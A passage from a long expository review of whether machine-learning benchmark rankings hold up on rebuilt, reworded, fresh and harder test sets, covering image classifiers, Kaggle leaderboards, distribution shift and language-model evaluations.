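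*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) introduced a new test set for CIFAR-10 to see how well models handle truly unseen pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) retested both benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they used 2,000 pictures from the larger collection that the original pictures came from, and two of the researchers took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs from Flickr, as the original had, from about the same years. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given object. The share of workers who select a photograph is its *selection frequency*. Recht and colleagues chose 10,000 photographs with selection frequencies similar to those in the original set.

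Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' order barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model kept first place, and seven models from across the list moved by at most two places. On ImageNet, the original leader, with 82.9%, fell to third, and the fourth-place model, with 82.5%, rose to first. Both scored 72.2% on the new photographs, so they were nearly tied on both tests.

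The losses were unequal, but the weaker models generally lost more. On CIFAR-10, a straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7.

A slope of 1.69 means a 1-point gap on the old test becomes a gap of about 1.7 points on the new one. For example, the best model and a much older method were 12.8 points apart on the old pictures and 22.4 points apart on the new ones. Wider gaps make reversals less likely. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11, so gaps widened only slightly.

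The slope also suggests that later models did not improve mainly through adaptive overfitting to the old test images. If they had, each extra point on the old test would have brought less than a point on the new one, but on both benchmarks it brought more. Recht and colleagues note that overfitting could still have lowered every model's score on the new test by about the same number of points, but that would not change the ranking.

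They think small differences in how people selected the pictures explain most of the drop. To test this, they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidate photographs. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with matched selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower on photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher on the photographs that workers selected most often. This 14-point spread is about as wide as the range of accuracies among all the convolutional networks (a common type of image classifier) that came after AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep-learning era on ImageNet. Yet on all three sets, the relationship between the models' new and original accuracies was close to linear.

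### Public and private scores on Kaggle

A rebuilt test set always differs a little from the original, so comparing scores on the two cannot fully separate overfitting from distribution shift. Competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, usually avoid this problem because Kaggle randomly splits the test items in two. Scores on the public part appear on a leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the private part decide the winner.

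Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the two scores were nearly the same. They found more evidence of overfitting among the top 10% of submissions, but the effect was usually about a point or less. Five contests had larger average differences. One of these did not split its data randomly, and the other four had very little test data, such as 90 public items or recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

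The Kaggle study excluded rank changes by design. When many contestants have almost the same score, random differences between the two halves of the test can reorder them even if nobody has overfitted. With 10,000 items and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a score is 0.4 points, which is larger than many gaps near the top of a popular contest. The study is therefore stronger evidence that scores hold than that the exact order does. In the ImageNet retest, the order held even though the scores changed.

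In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, both overfitting and noise affected the top rankings. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. It had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Researchers later resampled the private test data and found that the winner's place was secure. The second and third teams were clearly ahead of the fourth but could have finished in either order.

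*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores in Kaggle contests generally rise together, with considerable variation. The public leaderboard shows each contestant's highest public score, which favours lucky submissions. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI systems on old Kaggle contests, found that human submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboard, so it compares the systems with the private one.

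### New passages and new categories

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, extended the retests from pictures to text. They used SQuAD, in which a model reads a passage and marks the words that answer a question. Its main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far the words a model marks overlap with those a person marked. They wrote four new test sets by the original method, one from Wikipedia, like the original, and three from other kinds of text. They then scored more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard, exactly as their developers had submitted them.

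The table gives the slope of new scores against old ones and R², the share of the variation in new scores that a straight line accounts for. The last column gives an approximate Kendall's tau, calculated from R² as (2/π) arcsin *r*, where *r* is the correlation, here the square root of R². The formula holds if the two sets of scores jointly follow a bell curve.

| Source of the new passages | Average change for models (F1 points) | Average drop for humans (F1 points) | Slope | R² | Approximate tau |
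|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | – | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The new Wikipedia test gave no evidence of adaptive overfitting. On the Amazon test the ranking was still informative but weaker, since a tau of 0.78 means that about one pair of models in nine changed order. The R² of 0.89 is high but leaves room for many reversals between models with similar scores.

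Comparisons between different kinds of test-taker, such as humans and models, may not hold on new data even when the ranking among models does. Human readers scored about as well as the best models on the original SQuAD but well above them on the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon tests, while the models stayed in roughly the same order.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, replaced the categories themselves to test whether the designs that won on ImageNet would also have won on a very different benchmark. They chose 1,000 nouns that were not ImageNet categories and took 1,000 pictures for each from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. A program matched pictures to nouns using the captions, and nobody checked the results, so the labels contain many more errors than ImageNet's. The new dataset differs enough from ImageNet that a classifier could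 identify which of the two a picture came from 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, and trained them from scratch on the new data. They set the same tuning budget for every design in advance, to avoid steering the results toward the expected order. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best design's accuracy was about 1.5 times AlexNet's on both datasets. Across all nine designs, accuracy relative to AlexNet correlated at 0.99 between the two datasets.

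The exact match at the top may be partly luck, because some of the best designs have very similar accuracies. The nine designs were also all milestones, many clearly better than their predecessors. Salaudeen and Hardt cite an earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues, who retrained ImageNet designs on other image collections. The rankings did not fully replicate on smaller and older collections, although accuracy there still correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy.

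*ImageNot* is a controlled comparison of methods because every design was trained on the same new data, so it provides little evidence about trained models tested on new pictures without retraining. Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tested that case by recreating ImageNet's categories with pictures from LAION. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on the recreation, but *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a review of such evidence, describes their ranking as stable.

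### Accuracy on the line

Several retests had found a nearly straight-line relationship between models' old and new scores. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined how general this pattern was by evaluating more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks. Most of the models were trained on a single dataset and then tested on two others, one from the same source as the training data and one from a shifted source. The shifts included fog added to pictures, satellite images from later years and photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations.

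They plotted the two accuracies on a *probit* scale, which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. It converts an accuracy into the value that has that share of a standard bell curve below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. For many shifts, the models fell close to a straight line on this scale. R² was 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test, 0.997 for 1,060 models on another rebuilt CIFAR-10 test and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images. Training a model for longer or on more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it.

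A higher accuracy always has a higher probit value, so the conversion itself cannot change a ranking. If *a* is a model's value before the shift, its value after the shift is

*ua* + *v* + *e*,

where *u* is the slope of the line, *v* is a constant and *e* is the model's distance above or below the line. By the reversal condition, a model loses a lead of *d* only if its rival's *e* exceeds its own by more than *ud*. A ranking is therefore safe when the slope is positive and the scatter around the line is small compared with the gaps. Even an R² of 0.996 leaves some reversals. By the same bell-curve approximation as for SQuAD, tau is 0.96, so about 480 of the 23,871 pairs among the 219 ImageNet models would change order.

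Recht and colleagues had offered a simple account of how such a line could arise. Each model has a skill *s*, each picture has a difficulty *t*, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − *t*), where Φ converts a probit value back into a probability. If difficulties follow a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

Φ((*s* − *m*) / √(1 + σ²)).

A harder test has a higher *m*, which lowers every accuracy, and a more varied test has a higher σ, which narrows the gaps on the probit scale. Neither change can reorder the models, because accuracy still rises with skill. Recht and colleagues present this account as an illustration rather than the true explanation. It assumes that one number describes each model's skill and that images that are hard for one model are hard for all.

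Mania and Sra give a less restrictive condition. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) summarize it in two parts in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, meaning before and after the shift). First, an item must be about as likely to appear in one test as in the other. Second, a model must rarely be right about an item that a more accurate model gets wrong. Similar models tend to satisfy the second part because they share many of their mistakes.

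A change that looks small to a person can disturb a ranking more than a new set of photographs does. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, the R² between accuracy on the original and noisy pictures fell to 0.44, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.46. When they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the pictures, R² was 0.93. The ordinary noise considerably weakened the relationship between the two sets of scores but didn't reverse it.

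### Models trained on different data

Models trained on different data can lie on different lines, and the ranking of two models on different lines can reverse after a shift. Suppose the main line has a slope of 0.8 and a constant of −0.4. Models that score 97.7%, 93.3% and 84.1% before the shift then score 88.5%, 78.8% and 65.5% after it, in the same order. A fourth model, trained on other data, lies on a parallel line with a constant of 0.1. It also scores 84.1% before the shift but 81.6% after it, so it overtakes the model that scored 93.3% before the shift.

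*Accuracy on the Line* found such separate lines. Models trained only on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training formed their own line, losing less accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test than models trained on CIFAR-10. Two versions of CLIP, which learns from captioned web images and can classify pictures from written descriptions of the categories, were slightly above the main line. On the wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet also followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife photographs.

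Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training data often brought models back to the common line. This happened on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test and the satellite images, whether or not the models had earlier training on ImageNet. It did not happen on the wildlife photographs, so fine-tuning models on the same data does not always remove the effect of differences in earlier training.

*LOVM* (2023) studies how to choose among CLIP-type models for a new task using only a written description of the task. One baseline ranks the models by ImageNet accuracy. Because this gives the same order for every task, it does not capture how the true ranking changes from one dataset to another.

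### Features that help before a shift and hurt after it

A ranking can also reverse among models trained on the same data if they rely on different features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier that learns to recognize cows by the grass around them. Researchers call this a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

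Suppose model A identifies animals by the background, which gives the right answer in 95% of pictures before the shift, while model B uses the animal's shape and is right in 90% of pictures in any setting. A stays ahead if the background still gives the right answer in 92% of the new pictures, but falls far behind if that figure drops to 20%. The ranking reverses once the figure falls below 90%, so the ranking under a mild shift may not predict the ranking under a stronger one.

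The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data disappears in Camelyon17, a real-world set of breast tissue images from several hospitals. Models must detect tumours in images from a hospital that was not in the training data, where staining and imaging methods differ. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Among those models, accuracy on the familiar hospitals was almost no help in predicting which would do best on the new one.

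Teney and colleagues found reversals when they looked more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten versions of one network that differed in their random starting points and retrained only the last layer of each. They repeated this with ten random seeds and stopped after each of one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For most of the ten versions, models with higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy on the new one, though the differences in accuracy on the familiar hospitals were small. The pattern became much clearer when they added 24,000 models from a training method that pushes copies of a classifier to use different features. Accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the familiar ones, then fell among the models that did best on the familiar hospitals.

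They also showed how a study could miss this. When they kept only the models with ten passes of ordinary training and plotted all ten groups together, the downward pattern vanished. These models had similar accuracy on familiar data but very different accuracy on the new hospital. Past studies had compared many network designs, but designs that look different often make similar mistakes. Teney and colleagues also found reversals, to varying degrees, in four of five further datasets, where they did not use the special training method.

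Many of these comparisons are between versions of one network at different stages of training. They are direct evidence that choosing a version by its score on familiar data can be a mistake, but weaker evidence about leaderboards, where the models usually differ more. The clearest Camelyon17 results also depend on a training method designed to produce unusual models.

Errors in the training labels can make reversals more likely. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with *nuisance features*, details irrelevant to the right answer, can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy before and after a shift negative. A classifier that learns to reproduce wrong labels must use such details to tell the mislabelled examples apart. This may lower its accuracy only a little while the details vary as they did in training, but a lot once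 they change. If the models that fit the training data most closely also score best before the shift, they can score worst after it. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers after a shift and give the conditions that make it large.

*ImageNot* also has very noisy labels, yet it preserved the ranking. The two results are compatible because each design in *ImageNot* was trained and tested on pictures from the same source, so there was no shift to expose the nuisance features.

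The line may therefore be common because researchers have tested mostly mild shifts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and show that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line, so they conclude that these datasets are poorly suited to testing whether models avoid such correlations. They recommend looking for better tests in abrupt real-world changes, such as a pandemic.

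This objection concerns a common reading of the line, not the measurements behind it. A hospital that expects only small changes in its images may still be able to rely on the old ranking, but it has less reason to if it is about to replace its scanners.

A ranking can also hold overall but reverse on part of a test. Suppose classifier A leads classifier B by 90% to 85% before a shift. After the shift, A leads by 80% to 60% on half of the test, and B leads by 65% to 55% on the other half. A still leads overall, by 67.5% to 62.5%, but B is the better choice for someone whose cases resemble the second half.

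Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect, a method that searches shifted test data for subsets in which models with higher accuracy before the shift tend to have lower accuracy after it. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, sometimes making up more than half of the shifted test data. Because OODSelect searches for these reversals, the size of a subset does not show how often a randomly chosen group of users would see one. But the subsets are also coherent in meaning, which makes it less likely that they are just collections of chance failures.

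### From classifiers to language models

The retests with the most stable rankings compared models that had learned the task from the same training data, or at least finished their training on it. The models were similar enough to make many of the same mistakes, and no difference between them helped much on the original data but hurt on the new data. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may still hold, but these retests are no longer good evidence that it will.

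Language models often don't meet the condition of common training data, because developers choose their own. A question may be unfamiliar to one model and very similar to thousands of examples that another has seen. Miller and colleagues' theory of the line relating accuracy on original and shifted data assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. They note that additional training data can contain information about the shift and lift a model above the line. If each developer's data contains different information about the shift, each model may in effect have its own line.

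The SQuAD retest is the closest to a test of language models, but it covered systems built for one task. The organizers kept the test answers secret, so developers could overfit only through the scores they received. The web text used to train a language model, however, may include a public benchmark's questions and answers. The retests found little harm from years of comparing scores on the same test, but they provide no evidence about the harm from training on test items. Only retests of language models can show how often this contamination changes their rankings.

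## Language models retested on reworded, fresh and harder questions

Researchers retest language models on altered versions of a benchmark, which range from reworded questions to a successor benchmark that demands a different ability. The evidence that rankings stay stable is weaker for larger changes, partly because those changes have been tested less well.

### The same questions in other words

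*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* retested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and the reading test RACE. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rephrased almost every question five times, producing 264,761 paraphrases. The answer options and their order stayed the same. The researchers then built 1,000 test sets by randomly choosing one of the six wordings of each question, and compared each model's median score on these sets with its score on the original wording.

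Most scores fell. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the reworded sets, five did about the same and one did better. But tau between the original ranking and the ranking by median score was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

The models' answers were less stable than their ranking. On average, a model changed its answer at least once across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions. Some of these changes cancel out in the model's score, because a rewording may make one right answer wrong and another wrong answer right. Among the larger models, the more accurate ones also answered more consistently (correlation 0.79), so rewording probably lowered the leaders' scores less than their rivals'.

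A high tau is easy to reach because the models in the panel differ widely in ability. On ARC-C's science questions, accuracy ranged from 22% to 94%, where guessing among four options gives 25%. The five best models were much closer, averaging 87%, 86%, 85%, 84% and 83%. If all ten pairs among those five had reversed and nothing else had changed, tau would still have been 0.96.

The scoring method also raises tau. Taking the median over 1,000 sets removes most of the luck in any one choice of wordings, and each set keeps the original wording of about one question in six. Testing the models on a single rewording would probably show somewhat less agreement. GPT-4o mini, which ranked fifth, may have had an advantage on questions it phrased itself, though that would affect only its own position. The study did not include open-ended tasks, in which a model writes an answer instead of choosing one.

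Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, reworded mathematical theorems in eight ways and asked nine models whether each statement was true. They ranked the models separately for each kind of rewording. With 103 theorems, tau between pairs of these rankings ranged from 0.00 to 0.91.

Their most striking example comes from a smaller set of 50 theorems. When the rewording swapped the sides of a comparison, turning "√*x* ≥ 0" into "0 ≤ √*x*", Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 16.7% of statements and GPT-4o on none. When the rewording replaced a term with its definition, Sonnet failed on 6% and GPT-4o on 10%. The published failure rates and the total of 366 statements imply that only 12 statements had a swapped comparison, so Sonnet failed on two of them. With replaced definitions, Sonnet made three mistakes and GPT-4o made five. On the larger set, Sonnet's failure rate for swapped comparisons was 8.3%.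 Thomas and Thomas advise caution about the kinds of rewording with few items.

The finding about Claude Haiku 4.5 is firmer. Of the 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in their original form, Haiku misjudged at least one valid rewording for 41.9%, compared with 4.7% for DeepSeek V3. Haiku also had the lowest accuracy of the nine models, so its sensitivity to rewording widened an existing gap. The data were insufficient to distinguish most of the models between Haiku and DeepSeek V3.

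### What four faulty paraphrases did to a ranking

A paraphrase is a structure-preserving change only if it keeps the meaning. Thomas and Thomas checked whether the paraphrases did so in MathCheck, a benchmark that pairs mathematics problems with rewordings by GPT-4 Turbo. They ran four models on 129 groups, each containing an original problem and its rewording. Their program flagged a group if all four models solved the original but at least three failed the rewording.

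It flagged four groups. In one, the rewording left out units needed for the calculation. In another, a wordy rewording led three of the models to give the whole length of a throw instead of the distance by which it exceeded a certain range. The table shows how many groups each model solved in both wordings, with the counts converted from the published percentages.

| Model | Solved, of all 129 groups | Rank | Solved, of the 125 groups left | Rank |
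|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 | 1 | 123 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 122 | 2 | 119 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku | 121 | 3 | 121 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 | 4 | 120 | 3 |

GPT-4o led Haiku by one group and DeepSeek by two. Only GPT-4o gave the expected answer to three of the faulty rewordings, so removing them lowered its total by three groups and didn't change the other models' totals.

Thomas and Thomas describe this as reranking a published benchmark, but their ranking covers only the four models they ran, whereas MathCheck's developers evaluated more than 26. The same four models' answers also determined which groups to remove. The program flags a rewording only if at most one of the four models solved it, and that model then loses the credit. This is fair if the rewording is faulty, but it would penalize a model for solving a valid rewording that was too hard for the other three.

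Thomas and Thomas examined 40 groups by hand and found four more bad rewordings that the program had missed, including one that changed "four times as old" to "four times more than". The program missed them because the models had still given the expected answers. The audit therefore doesn't establish a correct order for the four models, and models next to each other in the ranking are still only one or two groups apart. But it shows that a 3% error rate in the paraphrases is enough to reorder models this close together.

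### New numbers and new problems

Changing the numbers in a problem is a stricter test than changing the words, because a memorized answer becomes wrong. Much of this work uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps to solve. In 2024 researchers at Apple built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, then generating 50 versions of each. Models' accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and it varied between versions.

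A ranking from a single version of GSM-Symbolic is based on 100 problems. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of each score is 4 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the variation in scores between versions. Averaging over all 50 versions removes most of the chance variation due to the numbers used in the problems, but the ranking still depends on the same 100 templates.

GSM1k, also from 2024, contains about 1,200 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on them than on GSM8K. Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the scores of the strongest models of the time fell little. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorized it.

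A reversal is most likely when a model from an affected family scored only slightly higher than a rival from another family. A drop of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence about an individual model, because with two tests of this size and accuracy around 80%, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is about 1.6 points.

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) used a program to change the numbers in word problems while keeping the same calculation. The program works out the calculation behind each problem, chooses new small numbers that fit the story, rewrites the text and recomputes the answer. On the altered GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma 4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B) lost between 12 and 26 points. The same kind of change had little effect on two collections of shorter, more regular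 problems, where most results stayed near or above 98%.

The losses on GSM8K are probably larger than they would be on the whole benchmark, because Barker and colleagues altered only problems that a model had already solved. Some of those successes were lucky, so a model would fail a few of the same problems on a second attempt even with the original numbers. Still, the smallest and largest losses were 13.7 points apart, and differences that size across the whole benchmark could reverse most leads on a typical leaderboard. Three models form only three pairs, which is too few to tell how often such reversals happen.

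*GSM-SEM* (2026) changes the facts of a GSM8K problem as well as its surface details, whereas paraphrases, new names and new numbers leave most of those facts in place. It also generates new variants for each use, because developers can train on a fixed set once it is public.

### Public tests and fresh ones

Evaluators can also keep a large stock of questions private and give every model a fresh selection. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses about 220,000 questions, most of which a language model derived from Chinese university exams. Each model gets a separate random sample of 1,000, and GPT-4o marks the answers.

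For six models, they compared the resulting order with the orders on two public collections of exam questions, C-Eval and AGIEval.

| Model | Private score | Private rank | C-Eval rank | AGIEval rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 89.6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
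| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

C-Eval reverses the private test's order for four of the 15 pairs of models (tau 0.47), and AGIEval does so for two (tau 0.73). Two unrelated rankings of six models would reach a tau of at least 0.47 about 14% of the time and at least 0.73 about 3% of the time. All but one of the reversals involve models that scored within 1.5 points of each other on the private test. In the exception, C-Eval puts Claude Sonnet 4 ahead of DeepSeek-V3, which scored 5.1 points higher on the private test.

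Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences in rank to contamination. To test for it, they removed words from 1,000 questions and counted how often each model could restore them. They report that Claude and Doubao, the two models whose ranks benefited most from C-Eval, restored the words most often. Their counts contradict this, because DeepSeek completed 136 of the C-Eval questions and Doubao only 117. Yet DeepSeek ranks two places lower on C-Eval than on the private test.

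A model that guesses well can restore missing words in a question it has never seen. Claude completed 224 questions from C-Eval but also 179 from the private collection, and the difference between those counts is a better indication of contamination than the C-Eval count alone. The difference is 45 for Claude, 41 for Doubao and 56 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek therefore shows the most evidence of contamination, yet C-Eval ranked it too low if the private ranking is right. The rankings may differ simply because the tests cover different material and are scored differently. Zhang and colleagues have since published their questions, so future models could be trained on them too.

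Even two fresh tests of the same kind will not produce exactly the same ranking, so a fresh test needs a baseline for comparison. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new test items for four kinds of behaviour and compared 24 models' ranks on them with their ranks on aiXamine, an existing leaderboard with fixed tests. To provide a baseline, they generated each new test three times and measured how well the three rankings agreed.

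The tests cover hallucination (giving false answers to factual questions), over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), privacy (keeping personal details in a document confidential) and safety (refusing harmful requests). In the table, the agreement between fresh tests comes from the stability scores that Deniz and colleagues report. The agreement between fixed and fresh tests is calculated from the ranks they list for 14 of the models.

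| Behaviour | Tau between fresh tests | Tau between fixed and fresh tests | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.74 | 0.78 | Gemma 4 31B, 5th to 10th | Grok 4, 10th to 6th |
| Over-refusal | 0.85 | 0.60 | GPT-4o, 3rd to 9th | Gemma 4 31B, 9th to 5th (also Claude 4.5, 11th to 7th) |
| Privacy | 0.96 | 0.27 | DeepSeek-R1, 2nd to 11th | GPT-5, 9th to 2nd |
| Safety | 0.93 | 0.14 | GPT-4o, 6th to 12th | Qwen3.5-27B, 14th to 3rd |

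For hallucination, the fixed test agrees with a fresh one about as well as two fresh ones agree with each other. The top four models, GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o, kept their places. Gemma 4 fell five places, but its score of 89.1% on the new questions was only 1.8 points below the fifth-place model's 90.9%.

The safety and privacy rankings changed far too much for that explanation. Across all 24 models, tau for safety was −0.016, so the order on the fixed test was essentially unrelated to the order on the new requests. GPT-4o fell from 97.3% on the fixed test to 68.0% on the new one, while Qwen3.5-27B rose from 85.6% to 99.1%.

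The age of the questions explains only part of the disagreement between the old and new safety rankings. aiXamine's safety score averages nine tests, seven of which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and two of which measure whether its output contains harmful language. When Deniz and colleagues kept only the seven refusal tests, tau with the fresh ranking rose from −0.016 to 0.67. The old refusal tests therefore still predicted the new ranking fairly well, but averaging them with the other two tests had hidden this. Keeping only the refusal tests did not help on another leaderboard, HELM Safety. For the ten models it shares with the new test, its refusal tests alone gave a tau of 0.51, slightly below the 0.60 for its overall average.

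The new privacy test tries to extract personal details in six ways, and models respond to them very differently. GPT-5 revealed nothing when the request was written as a database query, but it leaked details in 93.4% of cases when asked to paraphrase a confidential document. A different mix of the six could therefore change the ranking. The three fresh versions agree so well partly because they use the same templates with new personal details filled in.

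Deniz and colleagues also deliberately favoured items on which other models had disagreed. This widens the gaps between models and makes the fresh ranking easier to reproduce, but the new items are not a random sample of harmful requests or factual questions. The rank changes therefore combine the effects of new items, a different mix of tasks and selection for disagreement.

### Harder successors and Paul's prediction

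In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Paul proposes as a general rule that variants of a benchmark should keep the ranking if they preserve its structure, and make scores collapse if they alter it. Paul supports this with results on paraphrases, the ARC-AGI puzzles and software repair.

The rule predicts how models will rank after one kind of change, but only the level of their scores after a structure-altering change. Paul reports that the ranking held after one such change. The size of a fall in scores doesn't reliably show which kind of change was made. In Paul's example of a structure-altering change, software-repair scores fell by 16 points, which is within the range of 12 to 26 points that Barker and colleagues measured after only replacing numbers.

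Paul cites a tau above 0.9 for paraphrases across 264,761 questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports the same total, although its counts for the six benchmarks add up to 264,760. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to share that total, so Paul is almost certainly citing the same evidence rather than an independent confirmation. The study's limits, its wide spread of models and its restriction to multiple-choice questions, therefore also apply to Paul's argument.

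ARC-AGI-3 differs in structure from ARC-AGI-2. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, it enters an unfamiliar environment without instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. Paul reports a fall from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, but the first score belongs to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and the second to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The fall therefore combines a change of test with a change of system, although no plausible difference between the two systems would account for most of it.

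Frontier models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 are too close to zero to rank the models. In the March 2026 version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, Gemini had the best score of any frontier model, 0.37%. In the April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best, 0.50%. A ranking based on such scores may differ from the ARC-AGI-2 ranking, but the difference would be very weak evidence about which system is better at exploring.

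The collapse was also short-lived. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra had reached 62.7% by September 2026 on the foundation's standard harness, the less favourable of the two it used. Scores in that range leave room for wide gaps between models, so ARC-AGI-3 can now rank them in a way it could not at its release. Astra came out about six months after the test, so its developers had time to prepare for this kind of task. Its score therefore doesn't show that the earlier systems had a hidden ability to explore, or that their order on ARC-AGI-2 would have carried over.

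Paul states in the abstract that model rankings held between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer and harder software repairs. He reports a drop from 93.9% to 77.8% but doesn't name the models or say how many there were. A single pair of scores cannot show that rankings held, because that requires scores for at least two models on both benchmarks. Two unrelated benchmarks would, by chance, rank two models in the same order half the time, three models one time in six, and five models one time in 120.

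The gaps between the models' scores matter as much as the number of models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so it cannot reliably detect leads of less than 4 or 5 points, and some of its tests reject correct repairs. A preserved order could easily be luck if the models were 2 points apart, whereas almost any programming test would have kept models 20 points apart in order. It is also debatable whether SWE-bench Pro changes the structure of the task at all. Both benchmarks ask a model to change existing code so that it passes a set of tests, and longer repairs may need more of the same ability rather than a new one.

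*RehearsalBench* (2026) offers a better test of a large change because it tested the same models on both versions. It compares their ranking on a benchmark of forecasts about changes to companies with their ranking on changes that real companies had made. The two rankings agreed on which model was better in 89% of pairs, or a tau of about 0.78. Ranking the models by price agreed with the ranking on real changes in 67% of pairs. LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers, agreed with it in 60% of the 55 pairs for which it had both models.

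The models in the middle of the table scored too close together on the real changes to be ranked reliably. Sonnet, an Anthropic model, fell from second place on the benchmark to fifth on the real changes, but the models in fourth to eighth place all scored between −1.18 and −0.98. A test for any difference among the models on the real changes gave a *p*-value of 0.07, so if the models were equally good, differences at least as large as those observed would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

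## Changes of prompt, harness, scoring rule and weighting

Evaluators can change how models rank without changing the test questions. They decide how to word the instructions, which software runs the model, how to score its output and how to combine scores from several tests. Benchmark papers often leave these choices open, so two careful laboratories may choose differently.

### Why the same choice affects models differently

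The reversal condition implies that an evaluation choice can change the ranking only if it helps or hurts some models more than others. Answer extraction can affect models unequally because they phrase their answers differently. If a program searches the output for "Answer: B", a model that writes "the second option fits best" gets no credit. An evaluator can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, but this prevents the model from reasoning in writing first, which hurts some models more than others.

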